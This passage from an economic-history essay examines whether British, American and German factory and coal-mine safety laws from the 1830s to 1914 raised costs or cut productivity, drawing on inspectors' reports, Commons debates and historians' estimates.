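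Nardinelli attributed the longer-run decline in child labour to other causes, namely new technology, which had reduced the demand for child workers, and rising incomes, which had reduced the supply (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2023). Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, found that children's share of the cotton workforce had fallen significantly before the early 1830s and attributed this to the growing number of adults with factory experience.

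Technology can't easily explain why children's share of the mill workforce fell suddenly after 1835. Nardinelli's *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* estimates that children made up about 14 per cent of workers in steam-powered mills and 21 per cent in water-powered ones. Even if every water-powered mill had switched to steam by 1838, the overall share would have dropped only to about 14 per cent. The self-acting mule spread too gradually to account for the rest, taking some fifty years to come into use for every grade of yarn.

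Part of the fall may reflect false ages, however. Horner complained in 1837 that surgeons' certificates were unreliable, and believed that at least half the children certified as thirteen were twelve or younger. A mill could record a twelve-year-old as thirteen and then work her for twelve hours a day. The official count of children would therefore have fallen whether the law was effective or fraud was widespread.

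The most detailed recent challenge to Nardinelli is You and Tertzakian's *Child labour and industrialization* (2025). They matched children named in the records of two large cotton businesses, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt Mills in Derbyshire, with the 1851 census, and found that the census had missed about a third of them. After correcting for this undercount in cotton alone, they estimate that 58,000 children under thirteen worked in textiles in 1851, more than the inspectors had counted before enforcement began. At the Strutt Mills, the share of children rose from 17.9 per cent in 1838 to 22 per cent in 1841, then fell to 11.5 per cent in 1844.

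You and Tertzakian conclude that neither the early Acts nor new machines reduced child labour quickly. Quarry Bank installed self-acting mules in 1838, yet in 1851 it still employed eleven children in mule spinning, out of thirty-six in the whole mill. Comparing total numbers of child workers is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the inspectors' own figures imply that the textile workforce grew by almost a fifth between 1835 and 1838 alone. The same number of children in 1851 would therefore have been a much smaller share of the workforce.

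The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle reports another series, by S. J. Chapman, in which the share of children under thirteen fell from 13.4 per cent in 1835 to 4.6 per cent in 1850, then rose to 10.4 per cent in 1869. The rise suggests that neither machines nor the law had permanently displaced children. One possible reason for it is that the 1844 Act let mills employ children from the age of eight for half the day.

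Owners who kept their child workers had to reorganise. Senior found that most of the mills he visited worked one set of children for the first eight hours and ran without them for the last four, when the quantity and quality of output fell. The alternative was a relay system, typically with three children sharing the work of two. At the Deanston mill in Perthshire, the manager and overseers told Horner that relays had been awkward at first but ran smoothly within four months, which suggests the disruption was temporary. By May 1837, 524 of the 1,289 factories in Horner's district used relays.

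### Why some owners wanted the law

These costs did not fall equally on all mills. The economist Howard Marvel (1977) argued in *Factory Regulation* that large textile manufacturers backed the 1833 Act because it would hurt their smaller rivals. Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) summarises his reasoning. Small mills tended to use water power and relied more on children. When drought or flood stopped the wheel, their owners wanted to make up lost time with long hours, which the Act prevented. Large steam-powered mills employed fewer children and had steadier power, so the Act hurt them less.

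As evidence, Marvel showed that inspectors penalised small mills disproportionately. He was not sure whether this reflected the political influence of the large mills or more offences at the small ones. Senior's interviews partly fit the theory, since all but two of the owners he met approved of the substance of the Act, though they complained bitterly about the paperwork. But large firms did not always rely on steam. Quarry Bank belonged to one of the largest cotton firms in Britain, and Samuel Greg had built it beside a river for the water power. You and Tertzakian find that large, advanced mills were probably best placed to keep employing children, because they could more easily pay for schools and organise relays.

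If Marvel is right, industry averages may hide some of the law's cost. Suppose half the workers are in steam-powered mills that make 12 yards per worker per hour and half are in water-powered mills that make 8, so the average is 10. A law then lowers productivity by 2 per cent in every mill, and half the workers in the water-powered mills move to the steam-powered ones. The average rises to about 10.8 yards, even though every mill has become less productive.

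## Guards on machinery in Britain and the United States

The British mills whose hours Parliament limited also had to guard their machinery. Their owners resisted guards on overhead shafts from 1854 to 1856, and the dispute produced some of the few surviving figures on the cost of guards. Later, American state inspectors recorded how often they had to order guards installed.

### Why overhead shafts were dangerous

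A mill's steam engine turned long shafts, many of which ran just below the ceilings. Drums on each shaft drove leather belts, called straps, which drove the machines. The shafts, drums and pulleys were known as mill-gearing. Many owners believed that a shaft more than seven feet above the floor could not hurt anyone because no one could reach it.

But a strap that slipped off its drum could coil around the bare shaft and drag up anyone holding it. Hansard's *Factories Bill*, a record of a Commons debate in April 1856, includes the case of Luke Carter, aged eighteen, who was holding a broken strap while a workmate mended it. The strap pulled him up to a shaft almost eight and a half feet above the floor and killed him.

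Owners could guard against this by enclosing the shaft in a wood or iron casing, which kept everything off it, or, more cheaply, by fixing a strap-hook beside the drum to catch a falling strap. One Bradford firm had fitted hooks to all its drums except one, and at that drum a strap dragged a boy of about sixteen round the shaft.

### The dispute of 1854 to 1856

The 1844 Act required owners to fence mill-gearing securely at any height. For other machines, an inspector first had to give notice that they were dangerous, and the owner could take the matter to arbitration. For almost ten years the inspectors did not insist that owners fence high shafts, and one inspector declared accidents there impossible. After several severe accidents at heights of eight to ten feet, the inspectors announced in a circular of 31 January 1854 that they would enforce the duty in full. Fielding and Smith (1970),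 in *Hard Times and the Factory Controversy*, quote a second circular, which reported that unfenced shafts killed or maimed more than forty people a year.

Many owners took the order to mean that they must box in every shaft. At a meeting in Manchester, one speaker predicted that cotton dust would collect inside miles of wooden casing, and that a spark would start a fire that would spread from shaft to shaft and destroy the mill. Henry Morley answered this prediction in *Fencing with Humanity* (1855), an article in Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words*, by describing an inspector's test. At a large factory in Hyde, near Manchester, the inspector asked to see inside a length of wooden casing that had been up for more than six months. It was as free of dust as on the day it was fitted. This is evidence against the claim that dust would inevitably get in, though one clean casing doesn't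 prove that none would ever burn.

In March 1854, after a deputation of owners visited the Home Office, Lord Palmerston, the Home Secretary, suspended the January circular and suggested milder precautions. Few owners adopted them, according to Household Words, and accidents continued, some caused by shafts nearly fifteen feet up. In January 1855 the Home Office reversed course again and told the inspectors to prosecute without waiting for an accident.

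The owners responded by forming the National Association of Factory Occupiers in April 1855. A meeting in March had already resolved to raise at least £5,000, partly through a levy that came to two shillings per horsepower. Under the resolution, which Household Words reprinted, the fund would defend owners against prosecution and pay their penalties. In August, after the magazine had publicised this plan, the Association's committee denied that it intended to pay fines.

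The courts then made the owners' position worse. After an accident at a Lancashire mill with high shafts, the Court of Queen's Bench ruled that the owner had to fence them however far they were out of reach. Owners could not literally comply. Sir George Grey, by then Home Secretary, told the Commons that casing the drums and pulleys would stop the whole mill. Colonel Wilson Patten, who sponsored the owners' bill, also complained that the inspectors contradicted one another. In January 1855 Leonard Horner had warned that strap-hooks alone did not make a shaft secure, but in March 1856 all the inspectors said hooks were enough for shafts above seven feet. Owners who bought hooks between those dates could not know whether they had complied.

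In 1856 Parliament narrowed owners' duty to fence mill-gearing. They still had to fence any gearing that children, young people or women were likely to touch in their ordinary work. For other gearing, an inspector had to give notice and the owner could demand arbitration. The Commons voted 169 to 33 against an amendment to protect every worker, according to Hansard. It also refused to make strap-hooks compulsory, partly because one member had seen cases where a hook would not have helped. But the bill extended the penalties for ignoring an arbitration award to mill-gearing. Hansard also records a supporter of the bill telling the Lords that arbitrators had decided against owners in fourteen of the seventeen cases under the old law.

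### Martineau against Morley

Harriet Martineau, a well-known writer on political economy, argued against the law in *The Factory Controversy* (1855). She wrote it for the *Westminster Review*, but the editor objected to its attacks on Dickens and Horner, according to the Martineau Society's *Continued Journalism; Last Arrangements (1855)* (2023). The Association published it as a pamphlet and paid her a hundred guineas.

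Martineau argued that the inspectors were not competent to judge which gearing was dangerous, and that a worker who climbed above seven feet was responsible for his own safety, even if his job took him there. She also thought the danger was small because shafts killed only about twelve people a year. William Fairbairn, a leading engineer, had reported that fencing horizontal shafts was neither practicable nor safe, and he thought strap-hooks would increase the danger. Martineau concluded that "our manufactures must cease" if the law stood as Horner interpreted it.

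Morley answered Fairbairn in January 1856, in an article that Dickens revised, with results from mills that had already fitted guards. About 1,500 of the 2,000 factories in the inspector Alexander Redgrave's district, which included Yorkshire, had some strap-hooks. Household Words reported that Redgrave had heard of no accident in six months from a strap coiling round a shaft, or from a hook. This is good evidence that hooks did not cause frequent accidents, but weaker evidence that they prevented them. Unfenced shafts had killed or maimed only nineteen people in the whole country in an earlier half-year, so one district might have had only a few such accidents anyway.

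The two writers also counted different things. Morley's figure of two thousand covered deaths and injuries from every kind of factory machinery, while Martineau's twelve were deaths from shafts alone. Fielding and Smith compared the original articles, the pamphlet and the reply, and judged Morley and Dickens accurate and Martineau wrong. But Morley made at least one mistake. In his first article, in Household Words, he wrote that forty people were killed a year, although the inspectors' figure of forty included people who were maimed but survived.

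Martineau's economic forecast failed, but that is weak evidence about the effects of a fully enforced law. Parliament relaxed the duty within months, so the cotton industry never had to operate under Horner's interpretation of it. The cost of guards to the mills that fitted them is a better test of her claim.

### What fencing cost

Sir John Kincaid, the inspector for Scotland, collected costs from three factories there, and Morley quoted them in Household Words. The last column divides each factory's bill by the length of its shafting.

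| Work done | Total cost | Cost per foot |
|---|---|---|
| Fencing 350 feet of shafting | £6 | About 4d. |
| Casing 251 feet of shafting above seven feet | £8 4s. | About 8d. |
| Casing 324 feet of shafting in iron, at Paisley | £16 4s. | 1s. |

The owners replied that large mills had far more shafting than this. Patten thought one Preston factory, among the largest in the country, had several miles of it. At the Paisley price, a mile of casing would have cost £264.

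That sum was small compared with the value of a large mill. If the mill in Senior's example had contained three miles of shafting, casing all of it at a shilling a foot would have cost about £790, or 1 per cent of the £80,000 invested in its building and machinery. Spread over ten years at 5 per cent interest, the cost would have been roughly 0.1 per cent of sales each year. Strap-hooks would presumably have cost much less.

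According to Marx in *Capital Vol. III Part I*, a Glasgow firm used its own scrap iron to guard all its machinery for £9 1s. If it had joined the Association, which campaigned against the law requiring guards, it would have owed a levy of £11 on its 110 horsepower, more than the guards cost.

These prices come from inspectors, who wanted to show that fencing was cheap, and from factories that had managed to fence their machinery. They also leave out any output lost while workers fitted a casing or opened it to oil the shaft. But the true cost could have been several times higher without coming close to ruining the industry. Lord John Manners, who opposed Patten's bill, pointed out that Patten had not claimed that strap-hooks were hard to fit or that making the gearing safe would be very expensive.

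If guards were so cheap, owners must have had other reasons to resist. Some objected to inspection itself. One member of Parliament who owned a mill said that strap-hooks of ordinary iron could break and fall on the workers. The Queen's Bench ruling also exposed owners to fines and lawsuits that no practicable fencing could prevent. This risk came from the wording of the law and was separate from the price of a casing.

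### Connecticut's inspectors and the new machines

American states began inspecting factories a generation later, and in Connecticut the rate at which inspectors ordered guards on machinery fell sharply between 1890 and 1905. When the state passed its inspection law in 1887, much of the machinery in its factories was already fifteen or twenty years old. Inspectors commonly found open gears, and set screws that stuck out from turning shafts and could catch a sleeve. In 1890 they issued 1.09 guarding orders per factory inspected, according to the US Department of Labor's *Inspection, Enforcement, Compliance*. By 1905 the figure was 0.05, or about a hundred orders from almost 2,000 inspections. Alba Edwards, who investigated the state's labour laws, explained in 1907 that most new machinery now left the maker fairly well guarded.

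Other changes could also have lowered the figure. Connecticut made only 250 inspections in 1887, so later visits may have included smaller and safer workplaces, as well as factories that had already obeyed an earlier order. But the share of factories that broke any part of the factory act fell much less, from an average of 50 per cent in 1887–1895 to 18 per cent in 1897–1905, while the law's requirements grew. Guarding therefore seems to have improved faster than overall compliance, as one would expect if new machines came with guards.

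Retrofitting a guard to an old machine is expensive because someone has to measure the machine, make a cover to fit it and stop work to install it. Indiana's inspector also found that many companies had no room for the devices he asked for but included them when they built new plants. A manufacturer who designs the guard along with the machine can put the gears inside the frame and use the same design for every machine he sells.

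Suppose a factory has 100 machines worth $200 each and replaces five of them a year. Guarding an old machine costs $10, while a built-in guard adds $2 to the price of a new one. A law that requires guards on every machine at once costs the owner $1,000, as much as he normally spends on new machines in a year. After that he pays $10 a year more for his five replacements, an increase of 1 per cent. Most of the expense is therefore a one-time cost of adjustment. A law covering only new machines would spare him the $1,000, but some of his workers would spend almost twenty years at unguarded machines.

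If the guard slows the work, however, the loss continues for as long as the machine runs. Wisconsin's labour bureau reported in 1898 that it was often hard to find safety devices that did not reduce efficiency. Workers on piece rates sometimes removed guards to produce more, which suggests that the guards slowed them down, or at least that they thought so. Other workers disliked the guards for their own sake. At a Minnesota furniture factory, the men insisted on taking the guards off their buzz saws. Within a week one of them had lost several fingers, and the guards were put back permanently.

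Some safety improvements paid for themselves. An Indiana woodworking plant installed fans that carried dust and shavings away from the workers and into the boiler fires, which made enough steam to power the whole plant. In Pennsylvania, a safer way of grinding saws also cut costs, but it was in use two years before the state had an inspection law, so the law was not the reason for it.

Inspection helped create a market for safer machines. Many New York manufacturers demanded machinery built for safe operation, which encouraged new safety devices. An Ohio firm advertised shaft collars without projecting screws by warning customers that the state's inspectors were rejecting the old kind. Because machine makers sold across state lines, factories in Connecticut may have benefited from other states' laws as well as their own state's.

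A rule that specified a particular device could work badly. New York's act of 1886 required elevator openings to have hatches that opened and closed automatically. The hatches did not work well at the speed of most elevators, so many employers refused to install them. Inspectors had to enforce the rule anyway. Fully enclosed elevator shafts eventually solved the problem. The Commons had avoided this kind of problem when it declined to make strap-hooks compulsory, but this left some machinery shafts unguarded.

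British mills also acquired guards as they replaced their machines. Marx, who drew on the inspectors' reports, says that by the early 1860s new machinery came with safety devices at no extra cost and that owners did not object to it. Factory accidents in 1858 and 1859 were 29 per cent below their level in 1845 and 1846, although the workforce had grown by 20 per cent, so accidents per worker had fallen by about 41 per cent. Marx credits mostly the new machinery, but also the heavy damages won by a few injured workers. He is not always reliable on this dispute, since he reports the Queen's Bench ruling as the opposite of what it was. The figures also cover accidents of every kind, but they do show that accidents became less frequent even though Parliament had weakened the fencing rule.

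### Did the inspectors enforce the law?

The survival of Lancashire's mills is weak evidence that guards were cheap, because it seems owners could ignore the law at little expense. Household Words reported that one large firm paid a fine of £10, plus a guinea in costs, for a woman's death, less than it would have paid for negligently killing a neighbour's horse. The magistrates who heard such cases were often mill owners or their friends. Magistrates dismissed the case over Luke Carter's death because of the height of the shaft.

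Fines by themselves gave owners little reason to buy guards. Redgrave's district alone had 2,000 factories, so forty shaft casualties a year across the country meant fewer than one for every fifty factories. Even if each casualty had led to a £20 fine, the average would have been less than eight shillings a year per factory, compared with between six and sixteen shillings a year in interest at 5 per cent on Kincaid's three bills.

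The number of prosecutions is a poor guide to how many owners complied. In one year Horner's district recorded 2,867 visits and only 28 cases of wilful neglect that called for prosecution. Horner took this as a sign that owners were observing the main requirements of the law, but in the same report he regretted that horizontal shafts were still not securely fenced. At least one inspector had stopped prosecuting over shafts while he waited for the higher courts to settle what "securely fenced" meant. A low count could mean that owners complied, that the law was unclear, or that inspectors thought persuasion achieved more than a hearing before hostile magistrates.

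The objection is weaker for Yorkshire. Strap-hooks were the rule there by 1856, according to one opponent of Patten's bill, while only about half of Lancashire's owners had adopted them. Yorkshire's owners would have had good reason to complain if hooks had seriously raised costs, but one Bradford firm that had fitted them wanted every drum in the kingdom to have one. This evidence is indirect, because nobody compared output per worker in mills with and without hooks, and Yorkshire specialised in wool rather than cotton.

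American inspectors also relied mostly on persuasion. New York's inspectors seldom needed even to hint at a penalty, although some employers put off repairs until a second visit, which might not come for a year or more. Minnesota's inspector had almost no enforcement powers but claimed to get as much compliance as inspectors in states with such powers. Indiana employers carried out about 88 per cent of their inspector's orders, even though a flaw in the 1897 act left those orders without legal force.

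These reports come from officials with an interest in appearing successful. If they are accurate, most of what the inspectors asked for must have been cheap enough for employers to accept without much pressure. But then many employers might have fitted the guards without a law, which makes it harder to attribute either the guards or their cost to the law.

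## Coal mine safety laws before 1940

European governments counted coal output, miners and deaths in most years from the 1850s, whereas nobody measured output per worker in mills with and without guards. If safety rules raised the labour needed to mine a ton of coal, output per miner should have fallen as the rules became stricter. Murray and Silvestre report in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* that British mines produced 274 tons per worker in both 1854 and 1903, while their death rate fell by 71 per cent. But output per miner rose between those years before starting to fall in the early 1880s. The fall followed three decades of new mining Acts, which could have caused it.

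### What killed miners, and what the rules required

Roof falls usually killed one or two miners at a time, but they killed more in total than explosions did. In Prussia between 1867 and 1900, accidents killed an average of 28 in every 10,000 miners each year. Falling roofs and walls accounted for about ten of those deaths and explosions for fewer than four. Miners also died when winding ropes broke in the shafts, or when coal wagons ran them down.

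Explosions could kill hundreds of miners at once. Coal gives off methane, which miners called firedamp, and a naked flame can ignite it. Coal dust can carry the blast through a mine, and some kinds of dust can explode without gas. French research on dust was misdirected for two decades because two eminent scientists wrongly held that it could explode only with firedamp. Then in 1906 an explosion at Courrières killed 1,099 miners. But large accidents of all kinds caused only 23 per cent of underground deaths in American soft-coal mines from 1906 to 1912, according to figures in Fishback's *Underground accidents in the bituminous coal industry*.

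European and American legislatures wrote rules for each of these dangers. The last column of the table gives the most likely effect of each rule on costs.

| Danger | Typical rule | Likely cost to the mine |
|---|---|---|
| Gas and dust explosions | Ventilation, safety lamps, safer explosives | Fans and men to run them; dimmer light to work by |
| Roof falls | Timber props | Time spent setting props instead of cutting coal |
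| Haulage accidents | No riding on coal cars | Longer walks underground |
| A blocked shaft | A second shaft | Capital, with little extra labour |
| Poor supervision | Certified managers, more visits by foremen | More hours of supervision |

Britain required second shafts after 204 men and boys died at Hartley Colliery in 1862, when a broken engine beam blocked the only shaft. Sinking another shaft was expensive, but the cost was mostly capital. Output per miner is therefore a good test of whether safety rules took up miners' time, but not of their total cost.

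### How a safety device can raise output

Sir Humphry Davy's lamp of 1815 enclosed the flame in a metal screen, so miners could work in places where a candle would have been too dangerous. If a lamp halves the risk of an explosion in any seam and the owner then opens a seam that is twice as gassy, the miners there face the same risk as before, and the country gets more coal. An unchanged death rate therefore would not show that the lamp had failed.

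Opening such seams can also lower average productivity. Suppose 1,000 miners each produce 300 tons a year from shallow seams. A fan then makes a deeper seam workable, and 500 more miners produce 240 tons each from it. Total output rises by 40 per cent, but output per miner falls from 300 tons to 280, even though nobody has become less productive.

Some safety devices saved working time. The first safety lamps worked only in still air, so they went out when mines began to use fans. A miner whose lamp went out might have to walk three miles to a lamp shop to relight it, or risk relighting it where he stood. The Belgian engineer Mathieu-Louis Mueseler designed a heavier lamp that gave more light and stayed lit in a slight breeze. Better ventilation also prevented explosions that would have stopped work and wrecked equipment.

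### Did the British Acts reduce deaths?

British coal mining killed 4.2 workers per thousand in 1854 and 1.2 in 1903. Murray and Silvestre attribute the decline mainly to lamps, fans, stronger ropes and safer explosives, and doubt that the Acts of 1860, 1872 and 1887 contributed much. Their main evidence is that the death rate had already fallen by more than half by 1872, the year from which the economist H. S. Jevons dated effective inspection, and that it rose in the next few years. Writing in 1915, Jevons thought that no reform before the Act of 1911 had made much difference.

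This argument depends heavily on the choice of 1872. Inspectors had been visiting mines since the Act of 1850, so they could have contributed to the earlier decline. The historian Oliver MacDonagh thought they had, because deaths from explosions, which he believed inspectors could prevent, declined while deaths from roof falls rose. But the death rate from roof falls also declined, by about a third in the two decades before 1872. This undermines his comparison but doesn't rule out an effect of inspection.

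Accounts from underground suggest that many miners and managers ignored the rules. One inspector often found men working in great danger for lack of props that lay unused a few yards away. If the Acts changed working practices so little, they can't have reduced output much.

### Why British output per miner fell

Economic historians have studied the fall in labour productivity since at least Taylor's *Labour Productivity and Technological Innovation in the British Coal Industry, 1850-1914* (1961). *Fifty Years of Coal-mining Productivity* (Greasley, 1990) concludes that no single cause explains it. Geology probably mattered most, because owners had mined the thick, shallow seams first. Miners then had to work thinner, deeper seams and haul the coal further through ageing mines.

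Output per miner also stopped growing in Belgium, France and Prussia from about the late 1880s. These countries had different safety laws from Britain's, but they too had to mine at greater depths. The average mine in Germany's Ruhr coalfield was 134 metres deep in 1850 and 523 metres in 1913.

Inexperienced recruits may also have lowered average output per miner. But British coal output nearly tripled between 1850 and 1880 while output per miner rose only modestly, so mines also hired many recruits when productivity was rising.

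Slow mechanisation better explains why productivity didn't recover than why it fell. Around 1900, some 345 coal-cutting machines helped produce about 2 per cent of British coal. Just before the First World War the share was 8 per cent, compared with more than half in the United States. Greasley finds that Scotland, which cut about 20 per cent of its coal by machine, had the best overall productivity in Britain. The same safety Acts applied in Scotland as in the rest of Britain, so they can't explain the wide differences between coalfields.

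The Eight Hours Act of 1908, which limited the working day underground, came more than twenty years after productivity began to fall, but it may have made the fall worse. The legal limit dropped again in 1919, to seven hours, so figures that ministers gave Parliament allow a rough test of the effect of shorter hours. The table uses figures from Hansard (1919) and Hansard (1937). A hundredweight is a twentieth of a ton, and the last column shows output per shift divided by the legal limit.

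| Period | Legal limit | Hundredweight per shift | Hundredweight per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1914 | 8 hours | 20.32 | 2.54 |
| September 1918 | 8 hours | 18.75 | 2.34 |
| September 1919 | 7 hours | 15.75 | 2.25 |
| January–March 1921 | 7 hours | 14.46 | 2.07 |
| October–December 1921 | 7 hours | 17.73 | 2.53 |

Output per shift fell by 16 per cent between September 1918 and September 1919, slightly more than the 12.5 per cent cut in hours. Senior's assumption that output falls in proportion to hours therefore fits coal better than it fitted cotton. One reason is that a miner's walk to the coalface took as long as before, so the lost hour came out of his working time at the face. But output per shift rose by 23 per cent within 1921 while the limit on hours stayed the same, so the end of the war and disputes over pay could easily have distorted the 1919 comparison too.

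The recovery between the wars is stronger evidence against blaming the safety rules. By 1936 output per shift was 15 per cent above its level in June 1914, with the Act of 1911 still in force. If that Act reduced productivity, the loss was small enough for better methods to outweigh it. The same is probably true of the earlier Acts. But nobody seems to have counted the hours miners spent setting props or tending ventilation, and a loss of a few per cent could have gone unnoticed during the long decline.

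### Inspection and new technology on the Continent

Regulation of continental mines became more centralised over the same half-century, and their output per worker rose. The table, based on Murray and Silvestre's figures, compares the first and last years with data for each country.

| Country and years | Tons per worker | Deaths per thousand workers |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1875–1903 | 143 to 180 (+26%) | 3.5 to 0.8 (−78%) |
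| Belgium, 1851–1902 | 126 to 170 (+35%) | 2.2 to 1.1 (−51%) |
| France, 1853–1901 | 144 to 209 (+45%) | 3.9 to 1.0 (−74%) |
| Prussia, 1852–1903 | 143 to 253 (+77%) | 1.6 to 1.9 (+17%) |
| Britain, 1854–1903 | 274 to 274 (0%) | 4.2 to 1.2 (−71%) |

Outside Prussia, there is little sign of a trade-off between safety and productivity growth. France cut its death rate by far more than Belgium did and also had faster productivity growth. Prussia's record suggests a trade-off, because it had the fastest productivity growth and the only rise in deaths. The state had loosened its control of mining around mid-century, and the death rate rose by two-thirds by 1870. But Prussia was also opening up the rich Ruhr coalfield, which would have raised output per miner under almost any law, and its deaths per million tons fell by about a third, from 11.5 to 7.6.

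Murray and Silvestre also used annual data from France (1880–99) and Prussia (1867–1900) to test whether ventilation or legislation had reduced deaths. Years with more fans had fewer deaths from explosions. After Prussia required closer inspections in 1892, deaths from roof falls were lower by 0.3 to 0.5 per 10,000 workers, or 3 to 5 per cent of their average rate. The results for the French law were mixed, partly because it had made unions easier to form, and unions may have appeared first in the most dangerous mines.

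The estimates for fans are too large to take literally. One implies that each extra fan prevented 0.15 explosion deaths per 10,000 miners a year. The Ruhr went from 20 fans in 1871 to 316 in 1900, so the added fans would have prevented 44 deaths per 10,000 miners a year, about twelve times Prussia's average death rate from explosions. Fan numbers and coal output both rose over time, so with only 54 observations it is hard to separate their effects from each other and from the time trend.

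Technology and regulation also worked together in some countries. Belgium made Mueseler's lamp compulsory in 1851, after a government commission had studied it, and one historian credits the lamp with much of the fall in Belgian mine deaths. Governments in France, Belgium and Prussia built permanent stations for mine safety research. Where the state tested a device and then required it, both the device and the law contributed to any lives saved and any output gained or lost.

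### Why American mines were more productive and more deadly

American coal miners died at a much higher rate than British ones. Between 1900 and 1904, the annual death rate was 3.5 per thousand in American soft-coal mines and 1.3 in Britain, according to Aldrich. A British journal estimated that American miners also produced three and a half times as much coal per shift, at half the cost, according to *RI 2094 Comparison of British & American Coal Mining Conditions* (Rice, 1920).

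Aldrich traces both differences largely to geology and prices. British coal lay deep and was expensive, so owners wanted to recover nearly all of it. Their miners worked side by side along one face and packed waste rock behind them to hold up the roof, a method called longwall mining. American coal was plentiful and near the surface, so owners could afford to leave pillars of it in the ground as supports. Miners worked in separate rooms between the pillars, where foremen could seldom watch them, and they blasted more. Most were paid by the ton, so time spent on safety cost them money.

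Accidents also cost American employers little, which gave them less reason to change these methods. But British safety law can't explain most of the three-and-a-half-fold gap. Much of it arose because American seams were easier to work and cutting machines spread faster there.

The comparison also depends on whether deaths are measured per miner or per ton of coal. If American miners had each produced three and a half times as much coal per year as British miners around 1902, American mines would have had about a fifth fewer deaths per ton, despite a death rate per miner almost three times as high. The rate per miner is the measure of how dangerous the job was.

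### State mining laws and inspection budgets

Pennsylvania passed the first American mining law in 1869, for its hard-coal mines, and by 1912 every major coal state had one. Fishback counted how many of thirteen common safety provisions each state had adopted. In 1902 the count ranged from none to eight. By 1930 it ranged from three in Texas to ten in Pennsylvania, and West Virginia's had risen from three to eight.

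Fishback tested individual rules and found that only three had a statistically significant effect on accident rates. One required foremen to visit workplaces more often, another required safer explosives, and the third banned miners from riding on coal cars. All three controlled what miners did. Fishback suggests that employers had used the law to impose discipline they struggled to enforce themselves. This explanation fits West Virginia's record in 1910, when 159 of the state's 163 mine safety prosecutions were against miners.

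One rule, if obeyed, would clearly have raised the labour needed per ton. Illinois and West Virginia banned "shooting off the solid", which meant blasting coal without first cutting a slot under it. To cut the slot, a miner lay on his side and hacked at the seam for several hours. The slot made blasting safer and produced larger, more valuable lumps, so cutting it reduced the value of a miner's output less than the tonnage. Miners routinely ignored the ban, which suggests that they found it burdensome and that it had little effect on output.

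Spending on inspection seems to have mattered more than the number of rules. Fishback and Aldrich both found lower accident rates where states spent more on inspecting mines. Most states spent less than $2 per miner in 1902, at 1967 prices, and several employed too few inspectors to make the visits their own laws required.

Historians disagree about how much the federal government did to make coal mines safer. Congress created the Bureau of Mines in 1910 to do research but gave it no power to enforce rules. The historian William Graebner judges that the Bureau and the campaign for uniform state laws had minimal effect, whereas Aldrich credits technologies from the Bureau with reducing explosions. Both can be right, because explosions caused a minority of deaths. The overall death rate was 3.9 per thousand miners in 1910 and still 3.1 in 1924, calculated from the counts in MSHA's *Coal Fatalities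 for 1900 Through 2025*.

Slowing the work would have been an inefficient way to save lives. *Work Intensity and Worker Safety in Early Twentieth-Century Coal Mining* (2018) uses data on about 500 American mines to estimate that working 10 per cent more slowly would have reduced deaths by about 5 per cent. At that rate, British miners would have had to slow down by more than 90 per cent to achieve the fall in deaths between 1854 and 1903. The estimate can't be reliable over so large a range, but it makes slower work very unlikely to have been the main reason for the fall. The same study found that the American miners' union reduced deaths with little effect on the pace of work.

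American productivity also kept growing as the states added rules. Output per hour in soft-coal mines roughly doubled between 1902 and 1939. Machines probably account for much of this gain, and it might have been larger without the rules, but there was no general slowdown.

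## Compulsory accident insurance in Germany, 1884 to 1914

Germany's accident insurance law of 1884 mostly required employers to pay for injuries and left working methods to them, unlike the mining Acts, which prescribed working methods. The law should therefore have hurt German industry if safety laws do harm by making workers more expensive to employ, but should have done little harm if the problem is dictating methods.

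### From lawsuits to insurance

The liability law of 1871 satisfied almost nobody. In 1877 the provincial government in Düsseldorf reported that the law gave workers no real protection in most cases, because they had to prove the employer's fault. Few workers went to court, and many settled for little or nothing. Louis Baare, who ran a steel and mining company in Bochum, remarked that a worker became a pensioner if he won his case and a beggar if he lost. Guinnane and Streb show that employers were unhappy too, because they thought judges sided with workers and awarded unreasonable damages.

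Baare proposed compulsory insurance instead. He claimed that the 1871 law ignored 80 per cent of accidents, according to *How a Prussian Junker’s power obsessions framed modern work-comp systems*, a hostile account of the German scheme by the American think tank NPRI. Two other steelmakers, Alfred Krupp and Karl Stumm, wanted stricter liability because they thought paying workers for accidents would create the wrong incentives. Krupp also had a commercial motive, since railways that had to pay damages whenever an axle broke would be more willing to buy his steel axles instead of cheaper iron ones. The insurance law passed only on the third attempt, according to GHDI, a collection of German historical documents.

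The scheme covered almost three million workers in 1885 and 9.2 million by 1914. Employers paid all the premiums, but the workers' sickness funds paid the medical costs of the first thirteen weeks after an accident, and workers paid half the cost of those funds.

Compulsory insurance seems to have lowered the cost of each compensated accident. One private insurer paid more than 500 marks per accident in 1882, while one of the new associations spent about 182 marks in 1886. But the associations compensated workers whoever was at fault. If Baare's figure was right, 100 accidents would have cost employers about 10,000 marks under the old law (20 payments of 500 marks) and 18,200 marks under the new one. The associations also paid pensions year by year, so most of the cost of 1886's accidents was still to come.

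### Bismarck's case against inspectors

Bismarck was hostile to factory inspectors for reasons beyond the quarrel over his own paper mills. In a letter of August 1877 he argued that the equipment needed to remove every danger from industry would be so expensive that few people would want to run a factory. He compared factory inspectors to the district building officials who checked steam boilers. Some of those officials, he said, had no idea how a steam engine worked but used their powers to extort money. Ayaß calls the comparison unfair, because the ministry planned to hire trained chemists and engineers with experience in industry.

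The Reichstag made state inspection compulsory throughout Germany in 1878 against Bismarck's wishes. It also allowed the Federal Council, which represented the state governments, to issue general safety rules. A commission made up mainly of industrialists weakened the rules that officials drafted. The draft had required workrooms to be free of harmful amounts of poisonous fumes, but the commission's version required protection only where proven equipment existed and the nature of the business allowed it. Bismarck objected even to this version. He wrote "What is considerable?" next to a clause that excused any measure that would considerably disrupt production.

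He accepted inspection when employers controlled it. The insurance associations, which were made up of employers, enforced their safety rules through their own inspectors. Like state inspectors, they arrived unannounced, gave instructions and checked on the next visit that the owner had followed them.

Bismarck warned in 1882 that limits on working hours could raise costs, lower wages and endanger exports, and he asked the Reichstag how far it could burden industry without killing the hen that laid the worker's eggs. In 1885 he predicted that cutting the working day by 20 per cent would cut wages by 20 per cent, which is close to Senior's assumption that output falls in proportion to hours. Ayaß finds that Bismarck's private notes show far more concern about workers' lost earnings than about exports.

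### How an association set its premiums

Musical-instrument makers had a single national association, while iron and steel had eight regional ones. Each association sorted its members' plants into risk classes and gave each class a risk figure based on past accidents. A firm with one plant then paid:

premium = (the firm's wage bill × its risk figure) ÷ (the same product summed over all firms) × the association's total expenses

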